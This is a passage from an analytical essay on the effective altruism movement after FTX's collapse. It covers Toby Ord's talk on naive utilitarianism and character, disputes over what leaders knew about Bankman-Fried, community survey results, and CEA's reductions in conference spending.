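Most of the talk was about ethics. Utilitarianism holds that only outcomes matter morally, and that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Ord does not accept the theory, but he had built effective altruism partly from two of its less controversial ideas: that helping people is very important, and that helping ten people matters ten times as much as helping one. Someone can believe both and still think it wrong to lie or steal for a good cause. Ord had warned readers of his book *The Precipice* never to give up their integrity, however high the stakes, and now wished he and others had been even clearer.

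Ord contrasted this with naive utilitarianism, which means making every decision by calculating which act will have the best consequences. He said utilitarian philosophers have rejected this method for some 200 years because people are biased and fallible, so using it tends to produce worse outcomes, even by utilitarianism's own standard. He recommended following common-sense morality by default. He said anyone who thinks they have found an exception should discuss it with friends and listen to critics before acting on it.

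He also warned against maximising. If someone can save one, 99 or 100 lives, the big difference is between saving one and saving 99, but a strict maximiser calls both wrong and only saving 100 right. Maximising is also risky when the goal is slightly wrong. Someone who pushes for more total happiness may at first improve other things that people value, but near the extreme may sacrifice them for a little more happiness.

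Ord treated character as a multiplier on a person's impact, with illustrative values from about −5 to +5 and 1 as typical. A project that would do 100 units of good under a typical leader would do 200 under a leader who scored 2, and 300 units of harm under one who scored −3. Character therefore matters most for people with the biggest plans, especially those who plan to gather money or power first, as people who earn to give do. Ord wanted people to reward good character and to avoid vouching for anyone they had doubts about.

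Ord said it increasingly seemed that Bankman-Fried had been a naive utilitarian who knew the standard warnings and dismissed them as "soft", though he admitted that nobody fully understood Bankman-Fried's motives. Hindsight probably colours this part of the talk most. In 2021 Todd had held up Bankman-Fried's unusual ambition as an example to an EA Global audience, and people might still call the same appetite for risk boldness if FTX had survived.

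### The objection about governance

Many readers of the transcript admired the talk. Ord commented under the transcript that he did not think better character was the only improvement the movement needed, or even the most important one. He was excited about many proposals for institutions, governance, funding and culture. He had chosen character because few people were discussing it, he knew the subject well, and everyone in the audience could work on it.

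Some readers still thought he had missed an opportunity. One asked why he had not at least mentioned the more important improvements, given the size of the platform. Another argued that an opening speech by a leading figure would lead listeners to think character was the main lesson of FTX. This critic said nobody tries to prevent crime just by encouraging people to be good, and noted that TIME had since reported plenty of evidence of Bankman-Fried's bad character, which had not been enough to avert the disaster. The critic had also kept asking for examples of substantial public discussion of governance reform by the movement's leaders, and nobody had been able to point to one. When someone doubted that listeners read so much into opening talks, the critic replied that members are heavily influenced by established leaders.

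The critics made the stronger argument. Ord's reasons explain his choice of topic, but he could easily have added a sentence or two about governance. His remedy also works only if people can recognise bad character and act on it. Whether they could have done so with Bankman-Fried depends on what leaders had heard about him before 2022.

### What leaders had heard

TIME reported in March 2023 that at least three people had warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and that others had also been warned, including Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Its sources said MacAskill and Beckstead were told repeatedly that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had lied, refused to adopt standard business practices and had inappropriate sexual relationships with subordinates. People interviewed after a fraud may remember their warnings as stronger than they were, but TIME also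 relied on emails and documents from the period.

The same article said that none of the early Alameda employees had expected a crime on this scale. That is a good reason not to blame leaders for failing to predict the fraud, but it is a weaker defence of their decision to present Bankman-Fried as a role model, because a reputation for dishonesty would have been enough reason to be cautious.

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation that Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, had commissioned from a law firm. MacAskill, who sat on Effective Ventures' board, later said the organisation had firmly wanted him to stay silent until the investigation ended.

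He gave his own account in April 2024 on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* He remembered the dispute at Alameda as messy, with accusations on both sides, and said he had mostly been in touch with the people who left. By 2021, he said, those he knew had come to think that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured, and one of them kept most of his life savings on FTX. If that is right, that person probably did not believe Bankman-Fried was a crook.

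MacAskill could recall only faint signs of trouble from 2022. Midway through the year, Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he wanted to give less than planned, though still around $100 million over the following year. In September, MacAskill learned in the Bahamas that FTX was raising money in the Middle East, and he asked Nishad Singh whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud, told him nothing was wrong.

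MacAskill denied that anyone had coordinated an effort to make Bankman-Fried the movement's figurehead. But he acknowledged that he had linked Bankman-Fried to the movement himself by advising the Future Fund, appearing on its website and praising him on podcasts. He said he had also tried to keep Bankman-Fried and the movement separate, and that the fund was named "Future Fund" because he had pushed for a name other than "FTX Foundation". The name did little to separate them, since the fund still called itself the FTX Future Fund.

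MacAskill's account conflicts with TIME's in places. A source had told the magazine that he "basically threatened" Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder, over the dispute. MacAskill told the podcast that he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation was heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. He also remembered the conversation as being about something else. On relationships at work, he said he had heard in mid-2022 only that Bankman-Fried had dated one person at Alameda in its early days, and nothing bad about it.

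In *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, AnonymousEAForumAccount (2024) listed this last conflict among several that leaders had not resolved. The post also quoted Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures in 2023 over disagreements about FTX. Kagan wanted an investigation "done externally and shared publicly", and wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs and promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person. Her time on the board gives the criticism more weight than an outsider's. MacAskill was defending his own conduct, and both he and TIME's sources were describing private conversations from years earlier. Only an investigator with access to the messages could settle most of the dispute.

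MacAskill's view of what caused the fraud was closer to that of Ord's critics than to Ord's. He had read Eugene Soltes's *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime, and concluded that fraudsters are often admired people who make thoughtless decisions when nobody is checking them. He therefore thought oversight was a more promising safeguard than judging character. He doubted that Bankman-Fried had calculated that fraud would do the most good, partly because it was a terrible bet by any standard. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, replied that some personalities might make fraud five or ten times as likely. MacAskill thought that was probably true, but wondered how well anyone could measure it.

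In 2022 MacAskill told Steven Levitt that wealth did not seem to be corrupting committed effective altruists. By 2024 he assumed that effective altruists were about average in integrity unless there was good evidence otherwise. In a more recent interview with the political theorist Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he still called earning to give the best path for a minority of people, and suggested that very high earners give away half their income or more.

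### Rory Stewart's phone call

In an on-stage interview at EA Global: London in 2023, Rory Stewart repeated a story he had told on a podcast, that the head of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had been very rude to him on a call. Stewart, a former British cabinet minister, had gone to work for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty.

Stewart did not name the person. The description would fit Beckstead, but one forum user thought it unlikely to have been him, and another pointed out that Stewart might have misremembered the person's role. A third suspected that the call had been less rude than it sounded. This user suggested that someone at the fund might simply have said it did not support work on global poverty instead of arranging another call, and that after the collapse people had a reason to distance themselves from FTX by telling unflattering stories about it. Another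 user objected that Stewart had been there and was the best judge of how he was treated.

He is the best judge of how he felt, but his feelings do not establish what the other person said. The fund was longtermist, so a refusal would have been unsurprising, however politely someone put it. The story is one person's account of a single call, so it is poor evidence of how the fund treated people in general.

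### Trust and satisfaction

*FTX Community Response Survey Results* is the best evidence of how ordinary members reacted. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, ran the survey in December 2022 with CEA, one of the organisations covered in the questions. Of the 1,312 respondents, 1,012 were among the 3,567 people who took the movement's regular survey, and 300 filled in a separate form.

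On average, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. Their other answers suggest that they blamed organisations and leaders more than ideas:

| Response in December 2022 | Share |
|---|---|
| FTX had given them concerns about organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours | 58% |
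| ... about the community and its norms | 55% |
| ... about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| ... about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |
| They had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders | 31% |
| They were less likely to associate with it publicly | 38% |

Most respondents still trusted all three organisations, though they trusted CEA least. More thought the community had responded well (47%) than badly (21%). Respondents were almost evenly split on whether it should look very different afterwards (39% in favour, 42% against).

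Most people who took the regular survey did not answer the questions about FTX, and those who did may have been unusually upset or unusually loyal. A Rethink Priorities employee acknowledged in the comments that it was hard to tell from the survey what had caused the fall, but still thought it fair to conclude from the other answers that FTX was the cause. Ratings in the regular survey, which had opened before the collapse, also fell in the weeks after it, among both more and less engaged members.

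A year later, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, asked 398 people to recall how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Those who had also answered in late 2022 had given an average of 7.4 at the time but now remembered it as 6.9, a gap almost as large as the original fall of 0.54. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of a slightly later time, when they knew more about the scandal. The figure of 0.54 is uncertain too, because it also depends on memory. The real fall was larger if people in December 2022 remembered their satisfaction in early November as lower than it had been, and smaller if they remembered it as higher.

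Current satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 to 6.77. A critic replying to Rethink Priorities thought this was a poor score for a community that people had chosen to join. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also declined, and 46% wanted more change in response to FTX, while 26% did not. But when people explained their dissatisfaction, only 13% named FTX as a very important reason. More named the choice of causes (22%) or leadership (20%), though some complaints about leadership were probably about FTX too.

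Only about 6% of respondents said they had stopped going to the movement's events. The true figure is probably higher, because people who had left the movement were unlikely to respond. By 2024, average satisfaction in the regular survey was 7.11, close to its 2022 level of 7.16.

### What CEA changed at the conferences

By early January 2023 CEA had told people to expect cheaper conferences, in *Update on spending for CEA-run events*. FTX's collapse was one of three reasons. Open Philanthropy also had less money available, partly because the stock market had fallen, and funders had more projects to choose from because the movement had grown. CEA did not say how much each reason contributed, so the later savings should not be attributed to the collapse alone.

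Travel money was the most immediate loss, and CEA now advised people to plan as if they would get none. It expected to stop serving three meals a day, and considered charging richer attendees more, limiting attendance and going back to unpaid volunteers. One commenter pointed out that late decisions on applications would now be a bigger problem. Several Australians had applied about 90 days before the London or San Francisco conference in 2022 and heard back only 30 to 40 days before it. CEA replied that a single application would cover every EA Global in 2023, so that people could book earlier.

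The 2022 San Francisco conference was the most expensive EA Global ever. In August 2023, Eli Nathan of CEA put its cost at $3.6 million, or about $2,400 for each of the 1,500 people expected. That was more than four times the cost per person of EAGxBoston. The figure excluded staff salaries and other overheads, which would add roughly a quarter.

Nathan also published a budget for the 2023 London conference, which cost £1.95 million. Catering took 38% of it and the venue 27%, while travel grants took less than 6%. Meals and the venue cost far more than the flights Rosenfeld's acquaintances had complained about, at least in 2023. Travel grants may have taken a larger share in 2022, when CEA was more generous with them. Large venues usually insisted on their own caterers, and the one in Boston charged $8 for a cup of tea.

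CEA had booked most of its 2023 venues before FTX failed, so the larger savings came a year later. CEA reported these figures for EA Global, without adjusting for inflation:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attendee | about $2,000 | about $1,600 |
| Contributions from attendees | about $282,000 | about $675,000 |
| Share of costs those covered | 4.7% | 16% |
| Cost per attendee after contributions | about $1,900 | about $1,300 |
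| Venue and catering in London | $1.7 million | $800,000 |

The organisers dropped weekend dinners, found a cheaper venue in London, cut a stage in Boston and did more of the production work themselves. Attendees were slightly more likely to recommend the conferences than they had been the year before, although they made slightly fewer connections. This suggests that some of the earlier spending had achieved little, as critics in 2022 had suspected. It does not show that the conferences were a good use of money overall, since people are likely to rate a subsidised weekend well.

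Even after the cuts, CEA spent more than it had before the boom. It reported total spending of $6.9 million in 2021 and $25.1 million in 2023. The 2023 figure was $4.8–5.8 million lower than in 2022, according to CEA, which implies a peak of about $30 million. But 2021 is a low baseline, because CEA ran only one EA Global in person that year and no EAGx events.

Attendance later recovered. *A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025) reported that EA Global: London in June 2025 drew 1,596 people, 12% more than the year before, and was the largest EA Global so far. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counted 2,943 different people at the three EA Globals of 2025, up from 2,294 in 2024, though CEA's overall spending had hardly changed. They attributed much of the increase in attendance to more email publicity and to moving the east coast conference to New York,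 and said they had not lowered the bar for admission.

Li and colleagues wrote that they wanted steady growth rather than another "boom and bust". They listed bad actors among the risks of growing, and said CEA was also trying to find a wider range of funders for the movement.
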